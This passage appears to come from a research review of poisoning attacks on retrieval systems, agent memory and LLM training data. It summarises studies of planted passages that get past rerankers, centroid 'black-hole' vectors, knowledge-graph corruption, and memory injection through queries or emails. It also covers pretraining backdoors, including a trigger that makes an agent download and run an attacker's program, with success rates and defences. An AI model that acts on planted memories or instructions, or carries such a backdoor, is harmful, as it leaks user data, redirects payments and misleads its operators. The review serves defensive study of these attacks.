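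*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) added a reranker to a system based on Llama 3 8B. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) added chunking and a reranker to several systems, including one based on GPT-4o. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions as percentages.

| Study | Planted text | Embedding search only | With the added steps |
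|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 72.6 | 34.8 |
| | CorruptRAG | 85.0 | 27.2 |
| | Written to suit rerankers | 91.8 | 63.0 |
| | Same, with a few characters altered | 82.2 | 72.2 |
| Nie and colleagues (GPT-4o) | PoisonedRAG | 88.2 | 13.3 |
| | Built to survive chunking and reranking | 92.8 | 92.2 |

The added steps stopped most of the older attacks, although they weren't designed for security. Yang and colleagues trained their reranker only on ordinary documents. They suggest it works because it reads the whole passage and can detect that the copied question doesn't fit the text around it. But they also appended the question to every candidate passage before reranking, which removed the advantage the planted text had from containing it. A company that installs a reranker without this step may get less protection.

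Reranking lost most of its protective effect once the attacker planned for it. The passages that Yang and colleagues wrote for rerankers state the wrong answer immediately, sound like an encyclopedia and stay on the subject. Good passages have the same qualities, so a reranker can't penalize them without harming ordinary searches. The attacker can write these passages without access to the reranker. In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker tests small changes on the reranker, altering about five characters per passage on average. With one planted passage instead of five, the stronger version succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS MARCO.

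Nie and colleagues wrote documents in which each part contains both the subject of the question and the false answer, so that a usable piece remains wherever the software splits the document into chunks. They assume an attacker who has models similar to the victim's or can see the reranker's scores. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time even with chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 words. This was a demanding test, because Korn's tests used much longer passages of 100 words. The weak results for older attacks may be partly due to the unusually small chunks.

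### Predicting the search and outranking genuine sources

An attacker has to anticipate what the agent will search for, but doesn't need the exact words. When Zou and colleagues rephrased the target questions, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. In Korn's tests, a false passage without a copied question still reached the top ten about 61.5% of the time. Maintenance agents may be especially predictable because alerts prompt many of their searches. An attacker who slows down the shop's checkout can guess that its agent will soon look up slow checkouts.

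A planted passage can easily outrank genuine ones if the ranking depends only on embeddings. Korn's planted passage reached the top ten in a collection of 2.7 million passages almost every time when it included a copy of the question. Outranking genuine pages is harder on the open web, where search rankings also depend on a site's reputation and a new page by an unknown author may never appear. An attacker can get around this by editing a page that already ranks well. *DeepStress* (2026) describes an attack called WARP that alters existing pages of user-generated content, which research agents fetch repeatedly.

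Getting the text into the collection may be the hardest step. Only staff can edit the shop's manual, so an outsider would need a stolen account, a dishonest employee or a way to plant the text in material the shop imports. Zhurekbay and colleagues list uploaded files, third-party documents and web pages as possible routes. If a company copies its suppliers' documentation into its own manual, those suppliers can also add text to it.

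### Agents that search more than once

Most of these experiments used systems that search once and then answer. In agentic search, the agent reads the first results and decides whether to search again, which gives it a chance to find contradicting evidence. Korn compared four designs, all using GPT-5 mini, on 921 questions with one planted passage each:

- Plain RAG searches once and gives the model ten passages.
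- Agentic RAG lets the model search as often as it chooses.
- A debate system assigns each of ten passages to a separate model, and the models argue over the answer.
- A recursive language model writes code to sort through about 2,600 passages on the subject.

The table gives attack success rates as percentages. It covers only questions that each design answered correctly without an attack, and only cases where the planted passage reached the system.

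| Design | Ordinary false passage | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 49.3 | 81.9 |
| Agentic RAG | 14.9 | 43.8 |
| Debate | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Recursive language model | 16.1 | 24.4 |

System design made a large difference even though the underlying model was the same. Korn can't tell whether the recursive model did best because it reasoned better or because it read far more genuine passages.

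The debate system's figures should be read with caution because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that researchers usually count a refusal as a failed attack, so a defence can bring the attack success rate close to zero by refusing most questions. Defences can also create errors. When Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without a defence in *Prevented is Not Protected*, the defended system sometimes gave the attacker's answer where the undefended one had not.

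Korn's test also favoured cautious systems, because it included only questions for which an ordinary search found a correct passage in the top ten. An agent that searches again benefits from the many Wikipedia passages that contradict the planted one. The shop's manual may have only one page on the database's memory limit, and if an attacker changes that page, further searches will find nothing to contradict it.

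*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), which tested ten models, notes that extra tool use lets an agent cross-check its sources but can also expose it to more false ones. The danger is greater for deep research agents, which divide a question into parts, search for each and write a long report. *FORGE* (2026) shows how one planted document, read early, can change the research plan and lead the agent to more planted documents. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) explains that several of these agents store interim findings and write the final report from them, so an early error can persist in their notes.

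Access to truthful evidence may not protect an agent from a false document. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents on tasks where the available records contained the correct answer. A single plausible document with a false conclusion often led them to adopt that conclusion, even on tasks they had previously solved. Stronger checking and easier access to the records recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance. A document that states a conclusion saves the agent the work of deriving one from the records, much as a planted diagnosis does in a server log.

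### Attacks on the vector space

An attacker who can't predict any questions may try to plant a passage that matches many of them. Zhong and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method that, according to *RevPRAG* (2024), repeatedly changes individual words or word fragments in a passage to make its embedding more similar to those of a set of sample questions. The resulting text is gibberish. When Zou and colleagues tested such passages on specific questions, the software nearly always retrieved them, but they produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time.

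Gibberish can still do damage by crowding out useful passages. *MM-PoisonRAG* (2026) reports that a single planted item reduced answer accuracy to 0% across all questions in a system that retrieves both images and text.

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "black-hole" attack in which the attacker writes vectors directly into the database and attaches any text they want. The attacker therefore doesn't have to find words that would produce those vectors. The attack exploits hubness, the tendency of some vectors to be near neighbours of a disproportionate number of others. Vectors near the centre of a collection have this property.

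Three passages on unrelated subjects might have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each has a cosine similarity of 0 with the other two. A vector pointing midway between them, about (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), has a similarity of 0.58 with all three, so it is the closest neighbour of every passage even though it isn't about any of their subjects.

The same happens in large collections. Let m be the total variance of the vectors, which is their average squared distance from the centre. For two vectors drawn independently, the average squared distance between them is

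E‖x − y‖² = 2m

so a typical vector is about 1.4 times as far from another vector as from the centre. With only a few dimensions, distances vary so much that most vectors still have some neighbour closer than the centre. With hundreds of dimensions, distances vary much less and the centre is often closest. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for vectors that follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. They also found that the region around the centre is nearly empty in real collections, so planted vectors there have little competition.

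The effect weakens as a collection grows, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a close neighbour for any question. Vectors at the centre of the whole collection filled only about 30% of the top ten places. Li and colleagues therefore divided the collection into more than 3,000 clusters of similar vectors and planted vectors at the centre of each. The table shows how the results depended on the attacker's access.

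| What the attacker starts with | Share of top ten places taken by planted vectors |
|---|---|
| A copy of all the stored vectors | 68–77% on HotpotQA, 47–58% on Natural Questions, 30–55% on MS MARCO |
| A copy of 10% of them | 62% on HotpotQA, 26% on Natural Questions, 19% on MS MARCO |
| Public questions and the same embedding model | More than 30% on ten of 14 collections, and up to 98% |
| A public dataset with ready-made embeddings | 71–76% on three datasets |

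An attacker who had no copy of the database and built vectors from public questions sometimes did better than one with a full copy. Questions tend to have different embeddings from the documents that answer them, so these vectors may be closer to the embeddings of users' questions. The question-based attack failed on the four collections where questions and documents had similar embeddings.

The attack needs more planted entries than its name suggests. Planted vectors made up about 1% of the collection, or roughly 52,000 entries for HotpotQA's 5.2 million passages, while PoisonedRAG used five texts per question. The attack's headline success rate of 94.4% counts any search in which at least one planted vector reached the top ten, whether or not the final answer changed. The effect on answers was smaller but still substantial. In a complete question-answering system, a score for overlap with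 the correct answer fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, another set of questions.

### Contributing documents or altering the index

The black-hole attack requires more access than PoisonedRAG. Someone who can only contribute documents doesn't choose the documents' vectors, because the victim's embedding model computes them from the text. To place vectors directly, an attacker needs write access to the database or must persuade the victim to load a dataset with precomputed embeddings. Li and colleagues note that sites like Hugging Face host many of these datasets and that users often load them without checking the vectors.

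Recomputing every vector from its text removes all the planted vectors. Li and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive to do often in a large production system, but a company could do it once before using a downloaded dataset. Checking a random sample would take less computation. If 1% of the vectors don't match their texts, a sample of 500 has a better than 99% chance of containing at least one mismatch.

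Other protections were less reliable. Adjusting all the vectors to reduce hubness cut the planted share of the top ten to between 2% and 12%, but searches then found only 59% to 77% of the results they should have. A filter that removes vectors returned in unusually many test searches cut the planted share on HotpotQA from 77% to 7% when the attacker used a copy of the database. When the attacker used public questions, the filter cut it only from 93% to 92%, because its test searches used stored passages and the planted vectors were closer to questions. Reranking did not help much either. If most of the candidates are planted, the reranker has few genuine passages to promote.

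An attacker might also tamper with the embedding model. Li and colleagues describe backdoors that make the model embed any text containing a rare word close to a vector the attacker chose. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) considers an attacker who supplies the retriever itself to an agent that searches repeatedly. This attacker doesn't have to predict the agent's searches, because the retriever receives each one as the agent makes it.

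### Corrupted knowledge graphs

Some systems search a knowledge graph as well as passages of text. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (checkout page, depends on, payments database), which link into a network. In GraphRAG, a language model extracts the triples from documents, and the system answers questions from connected parts of the graph. This suits questions whose answers depend on several documents, such as which pages will fail if a particular server fails.

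Attackers can again target either the documents or the stored structure. *RAG Safety* (2025) reviews earlier attacks that inserted false triples directly. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) explains that a false triple, besides stating a false fact, can create a misleading chain of reasoning or make part of the graph look more important, so that the system retrieves the wrong context. For example, if an attacker linked the checkout page to the wrong database in the graph, the shop's agent might restart a healthy server while the faulty one kept failing.

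Attackers who can only contribute documents must rely on the extraction step to add their claim to the graph. *KEPo* (2026) found that conventional poisoning attacks perform poorly on GraphRAG, possibly because the graph places an isolated false claim among many genuine facts about the same thing. The paper's own attack uses an invented sequence of dated events that ends with the false claim. The graph then records the claim as the latest event, which gives it the same advantage as CorruptRAG's story about outdated sources.

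Small edits to existing documents may be enough to corrupt a knowledge base. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes an attack that targeted chosen answers and succeeded more than 93% of the time. A second attack changed less than 0.05% of the text, which broke up the graph as a whole and reduced the accuracy of answers from 95% to 50%. A graph depends on the software recognizing when two documents refer to the same thing. If an edit in the shop's manual made "the payments database" look like two different databases, the agent could lose the connection between a fault and its cause, even if no document contained an obvious lie.

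*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* examines a graph of building rules in which an attacker might change a value. It cites research in which an automated checker reliably blocked planted instructions but had difficulty detecting swapped names and values. Changing a number also barely alters a sentence's embedding, so the retrieval ranking is unlikely to reveal the change. The paper also cites an argument for measuring the severity of errors, since attacks with the same success rate can have very different consequences. For example, a wrong episode count and a wrong limit for a load-bearing beam each count as one successful attack.

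## How does a false memory persist and spread?

Agents write most of their own memories, unlike the manuals and web pages in a knowledge base, so an attacker can try to get an agent to record a falsehood as something it has learned. The agent may then act on the record whenever it seems relevant, long after the web page or email that contained the falsehood has left its context. Reported success rates range from zero to nearly 100%, mostly because the experiments differed in what kind of access the attacker had and how much genuine memory the agent had.

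### How agents store and recall memories

A language model retains nothing between requests, so an agent's software keeps memories outside the model and adds them to later prompts. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides this process into extraction, updating, retrieval and use. In some systems the model saves memories by calling a tool, while in others a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to keep. In a new session, the software may add every stored memory to the context or only those that seem relevant to the user's request.

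| Kind of memory | How the agent uses it | Where an attacker can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved fact, such as a user's preference | As background for later requests | When the agent extracts facts from something it has read |
| Record of a past task, with the request, reasoning and result | As a worked example to imitate | When the agent saves a task that the attacker requested |
| Instruction or configuration file | As rules and settings for each session | When a misled agent edits the file |
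| Summary or plan | In place of the full history | When the model restates planted text as part of the summary, or an intruder edits the stored version |

An attacker who can write to the storage can falsify any of these directly. Other attackers have to work through the agent, whose software may drop the planted text, merge it with other entries or never retrieve it.

A falsehood can be more convincing once it is stored in memory than it was in the text it came from. If the stored version no longer shows its source, protections that mark outside text as untrusted don't apply to it. Records of past tasks also serve as examples, and models tend to copy their reasoning. A false memory that fits the current request looks like useful background, as a false diagnosis in a log does.

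### From a web page to a purchase

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketing page that makes an assistant remember that "the user prefers Brand X drinks". Suppose an office manager asks an assistant on Monday to summarize an article about catering, and the page contains such text. The assistant writes an accurate summary but also saves the false preference. Three weeks later, the manager asks it to order drinks for a staff party. The software retrieves the preference from memory and adds it to the context, so the assistant orders Brand X instead of the usual brand.

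The assistant then records the order. This second record is true, but it makes the false preference look like an established habit. If the manager later deletes the preference, the order history could still lead the assistant to choose Brand X. Microsoft has reported attempts to manipulate assistants' memories for profit.

The attack has to succeed at three steps, and its overall success rate is

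P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

If the three steps succeeded 90%, 50% and 60% of the time, for example, the whole attack would succeed only 27% of the time. Many headline success rates cover just one of these steps.

### Attackers who can write to the store

The best-known early experiment, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), assumed that the attacker had a lot of access. It added a few false records to the memories or knowledge bases of three agents, which handled driving, question answering and medical records. The attack also required a trigger, a short phrase in the user's request. A search program chose the phrase so that any request containing it would have an embedding close to those of the planted records and far from those of ordinary ones. For the driving agent, the planted records could show a sudden stop as the correct response.

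With less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, the agents retrieved the planted records 82% of the time, and the full attack succeeded 63% of the time. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1%. But the attacker had to add records, know the embedding model and get the trigger into someone else's request. Knowing the embedding model matters least, because triggers designed for one model often worked on others.

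Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, falsified the plans and histories of two web agents based on GPT-4o. In one of them, Agent-E, a planner lists the steps of a task and a second component carries them out, so the researchers inserted false steps into the plan. When these steps suited the task, they changed the agent's answer to questions of opinion in 94.7% of runs and to questions of fact in 18.7%.

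Getting the agent to send private data to an outsider took a more gradual approach. An unrelated instruction never worked, and one connected to the task worked 35.6% of the time. The rate rose to 53.3% when an intermediate step linked the user's task to the attacker's goal. In a recipe search, for instance, the plan might be to find restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and then share that address.

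The researchers also compared false plans with instructions planted in web pages. Without defences, both kinds of attack obtained private data more than 80% of the time. Marking web content as data and adding safety warnings sharply reduced the success of planted instructions, but false plans still succeeded 46% of the time against Agent-E. False histories succeeded 63% of the time against Browser-use, which has no separate planner. The defences made the model distrust web pages, but the false steps appeared in its own plan. Editing a stored plan requires more access than publishing a page, but Patlan and colleagues argue that this access is realistic when an agent keeps its state on the user's device or with an outside cloud service.

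### Attackers who can only talk to the agent

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary user can poison an agent's memory without write access. The attack, MINJA, works on agents whose users share one memory. In the paper's medical example, the attacker wants the agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data.

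The attacker first asks a normal question about A and adds a false claim that A's data is now under B's name. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and saves the question and reasoning together. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the claim each time. The agent retrieves its earlier records and copies their reasoning, so it keeps repeating the claim even after the attacker stops supplying it. The final record pairs an ordinary question with false reasoning that the agent wrote. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves this record and makes the same mistake.

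In tests on medical, shopping and question-answering agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded. The agents then made the error the attacker intended in 76.8% of the victims' requests on average, from 57.0% on one medical database to 98.9% on a shopping site. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to get into the victim's account.

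The attack in *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one message. The first part covers a broad subject, such as health, so that the software will retrieve the message for many different questions. The second part is a short string that makes the model produce an answer the attacker chose. A program found this string by repeatedly changing parts of it and testing the result at many positions in long, varied prompts. This search required full access to the model's weights, which limits the attack mainly to open models and their variants.

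| Memory system | Planted message retrieved | Chosen answer given, if retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| MemGPT | 37.2% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

Three older kinds of attack never produced the chosen answer in the same tests. But a string designed for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 failed completely on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. Designing a string for two versions at once raised the success rates on those two to 36.8% and 64.2% when the software retrieved the message. The attack depends on the memory system keeping the original wording, because a rewritten string would probably lose its effect.

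### Attackers who can only send something to read

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, argue that outsiders usually can't talk to someone else's personal agent, so the attacker in their experiments can only send email. In one example, the attacker sends a message claiming that a colleague's email address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the email to the attacker. Across five agents and four models, the agents stored about 98% of such falsehoods, and about 60% went on to affect their behaviour.

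Pulipaka and colleagues tested newer models by planting text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. They used one language model to write the text and another to criticize failed versions. The table gives success rates as percentages for models that save their own memories. The last two columns cover later requests related to the false memory and count only cases where the memory was in the model's context.

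| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false instruction about actions | Followed the preference or belief | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 42 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 54 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 69 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 83 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 85 | 80 |

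Sonnet 4.6 was much better at refusing to save false instructions than at ignoring them once they were in its memory. When researchers put a false instruction directly into its memory, it followed the instruction in 60% of related tasks. A model's resistance to text planted in a document is therefore weak evidence that it will resist the same falsehood in its memory.

Having a separate program choose what to save reduced the storage rate for false preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Sonnet 4.6. The false memory's relevance to the request had an even larger effect. When another model selected the memories in a test, it chose the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. With all three steps combined, false preferences and beliefs affected 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model,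 and false instructions affected 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks.

The attacks also worked in 24 of 25 attempts on the public web versions of both ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that real products are vulnerable but not how often an attack would work.

### Memories already full of genuine entries

Genuine entries compete with false ones for retrieval, and many early experiments began with almost no genuine entries. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the MINJA attack on a medical agent. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, reduced these rates to about 7% and 0%. The rates rose to 38% and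 27% when the agent retrieved ten records at a time instead of three, which left more room for the planted ones.

This was a small test with one pair of patients, and the agent ranked records by how similar they were in spelling, not meaning. Dong and colleagues had found more mixed results when they increased the number of genuine requests from 25 to 100. MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical database but stayed above 80% on another medical database and on the shopping site. They suggest that genuine records often ranked above planted ones in the first database because its questions were short and similar. The number of genuine entries probably matters less than how closely they resemble the victim's request.

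In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far. They planted text in one tool result, then had an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks. They compared five memory systems and used another model to tune the planted text to each. The table gives the results as percentages. In the first three columns of results, the memory started empty and each run had only one kind of task, such as banking. In the last two, the memory already held about 50 genuine conversations and the runs mixed four kinds.

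| Memory system | Later tasks where the agent retrieved planted material | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one affected task | Later tasks affected, with earlier conversations | Runs affected, with earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.4 | 44.0 | 71.0 | 4.7 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 30.6 | 9.3 | 30.1 | 1.5 | 12.9 |
| Letta | 72.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 | 2.6 | 21.8 |
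| Memora | 92.8 | 29.8 | 66.7 | 5.3 | 45.2 |

Mixing the tasks accounts for part of the decline, but every system was more vulnerable when Yang and colleagues ran mixed tasks without the earlier conversations. The conversations mainly reduced how often the agent retrieved the planted text and had little effect on whether that text entered the memory.

A low error rate per task can still affect many runs. Memora's agent went wrong in only 5.3% of later tasks, but these errors affected 45.2% of runs because each run contained many tasks.

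Letta keeps a small core memory in every prompt. When Letta started without earlier conversations, the planted text was about as effective after 30 sessions as after ten, but with earlier conversations, the text had no effect on any later task. Yang and colleagues suggest that genuine memories influenced what Letta added to its core memory and how it summarized new information.

Summarizing can also filter out planted text. Mem0, which extracts separate facts from each session, stored some form of the untuned text in 61% of runs, compared with at least 98% for the other systems. Tuning the text raised Mem0's figure to 77%. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack designed for systems that choose what to store. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were easier to exploit when their designs led them to save and retrieve memories more aggressively.

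Results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna show that the problem persists in newer models. But the highest early rates do not reliably predict what will happen to an agent that has worked for months on similar tasks. For such an agent, a false memory on a subject with few genuine entries is probably the greater danger.

### Attacks on an agent's own files

Some agents run on the user's own computer and keep their memories, instructions and settings in ordinary files. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, call these files the agent's self-state and name Claude Code and OpenClaw as examples of such agents. An attacker can use a web page or message to mislead the agent into editing these files. The edit may be as small as changing one digit in a spending limit.

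The operating system controls which programs can change which files, but the agent needs permission to update its own memory. Let π(x) be everything that a security rule can observe about an edit x, such as the program, the file and the type of change. For some malicious edit a and some legitimate edit b,

π(a) = π(b)

so the rule must allow both or block both.

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of altering a memory file on Linux. Making the file read-only blocked three of them, or four if the system administrator owned the file. The agent could still delete the file or replace it with another. Three stronger protections, including the security systems AppArmor and Landlock, blocked all six methods but also prevented an update the owner had approved.

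Detection involved a similar trade-off, between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. The researchers tested monitoring tools on 55 attacks and 60 ordinary sessions. A tool that checks files for changes detected 52 attacks but flagged 32 ordinary sessions. One that looks for unusual sequences of system calls detected every attack but flagged 58 ordinary sessions. A statistical classifier flagged only three ordinary sessions, but it could assess only 23 of the attacks and detected 15 of those.

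The system's records reliably identified the program and file involved, which would help an investigator, but legitimate edits left records that looked the same. Backups that the agent could not alter restored the damaged files. Chen and colleagues propose treating each update to an agent's memory as a separate security decision, perhaps made by a trusted program that knows what task the agent is doing. They did not build or test such a program.

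### Spread to other memories, users and agents

One false memory can lead an agent to write more, as in the Brand X example. Yang and colleagues traced whether retrieved material came from the original false entry or from entries the agent wrote or changed later. With tuned text, these later entries were involved in 37% to 63% of the sessions where the agent retrieved planted material, depending on the memory system. Deleting the original entry would not have removed the later ones.

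Shared memory lets a falsehood reach other users. MINJA relies on this, and so did an earlier attack by Patlan and colleagues on ElizaOS, a platform for agents that handle cryptocurrency. They planted instructions in a conversation history that the agent used for several people. The agent retrieved the instructions in other users' sessions and redirected those users' transfers to the attacker.

Agents can also pass falsehoods to one another, as Seer did with the attacker's fix in Tenet's Sentry demonstration. Sunil and colleagues cite two experiments with larger groups of agents. Malicious instructions spread through the agents' shared memory in one (Men and colleagues, 2025), and injected prompts passed from model to model through their normal communication in the other (Lee and Tiwari, 2024).

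These demonstrations took place in particular systems, and none shows a falsehood spreading through a whole market or industry. For that to happen through messages alone, each agent that passes on the falsehood would have to cause more than one other agent, on average, to pass it on. Suppose that ten agents read the messages of each agent that passes it on, half of them store the falsehood, and a tenth of those pass it on. Each one then leads to only 0.5 more, and the spread soon stops. With 30 readers the figure is 1.5, and the falsehood could keep spreading. The experiments described here did not measure these quantities for agents in everyday use, so forecasts of system-wide cascades remain speculative.

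A popular web page could mislead many agents at once, even if they never exchange messages. Pulipaka and colleagues planted text in many kinds of document using the same template, and it worked on models from several companies. But the agents would not all respond the same way, because their models and memory systems differ and some already hold genuine memories on the subject.

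## How much training data must an attacker control?

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. An agent's owner can delete a false note from its memory, but a falsehood learned in training has no entry to delete, because the model keeps only the effect of its training text on its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In the best-known experiment, about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in every size of model tested, including the largest, which was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Later experiments show that the number of documents needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do and on the training that follows.

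### How poisoned examples change a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token of a huge text collection from the tokens before it. After each batch of text, the software adjusts the weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L measures how badly the model predicted the batch, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. Each step makes the text in the batch a little more probable, whoever wrote it. If gibberish follows a rare phrase in every document that contains the phrase, training on each of those documents makes the model more likely to produce gibberish after the phrase.

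A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase. Few clean documents contain the trigger, so the rest of the training data does little to counteract the poisoned documents.

True text on a subject makes it harder to plant a specific false belief about it in a model. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes "poisoning by repetition" in models that developers keep updating with newly collected text. The false statements must appear often enough to shift the weights away from what the model learned earlier, but they can still be a minority of the data.

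General degradation makes the model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures it through perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly. If ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text is approximately

Δ(ε) ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a were 1, for example, a tenth of the poisoned share would do a tenth of the damage. An attacker who wants to spoil a model in general therefore needs a percentage of its data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text.

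All three effects are harder to locate and remove than a bad document. Deleting a page from a training set doesn't change a model already trained on it, and the weights that hold the falsehood also hold much of what the model does correctly. Ordinary tests are unlikely to expose a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes what was then the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smallest sizes also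 on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic explains that an attacker could put such a trigger on a website to make models useless whenever they fetch the page.

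The researchers gave each model 300 excerpts of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. An increase of 50 with the trigger already meant noticeably broken text. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size that had been trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work reliably on any model with only 100.

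A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

This was 420,000 out of 260 billion (0.00016%) for the largest model and out of 12 billion (0.0035%) for the smallest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length that would require.

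| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The failed attacks are also evidence that the number of documents matters more than their share of the training data. Attacks with 100 documents failed on the smallest model, even though those documents made up 0.0014% of its data, nearly nine times the share that 250 documents made up in the successful attacks on the largest model.

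Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of poisoned examples by clean text. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, which gave the model fewer such steps, the attack needed more examples.

The pattern held for two other behaviours. One trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Another made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. For that attack, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000.

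The headline figure is often quoted without its limits. Producing gibberish after a fixed phrase is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and 13 billion parameters is far below the size of a frontier model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survived the fine-tuning and safety training that every commercial model goes through, although continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, not producing enough of them, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

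### Backdoors that survive an agent's training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. They also included the later training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned each into an agent that works through a computer's command line. This later training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning on example tasks, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

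One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's machines, so the attacker would not have to plant anything after training. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

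| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

These rates count an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works. That suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it makes the rates higher than the risk on any single attempt. The rise in success rates with model size is more worrying, since it appeared with both triggers. Poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

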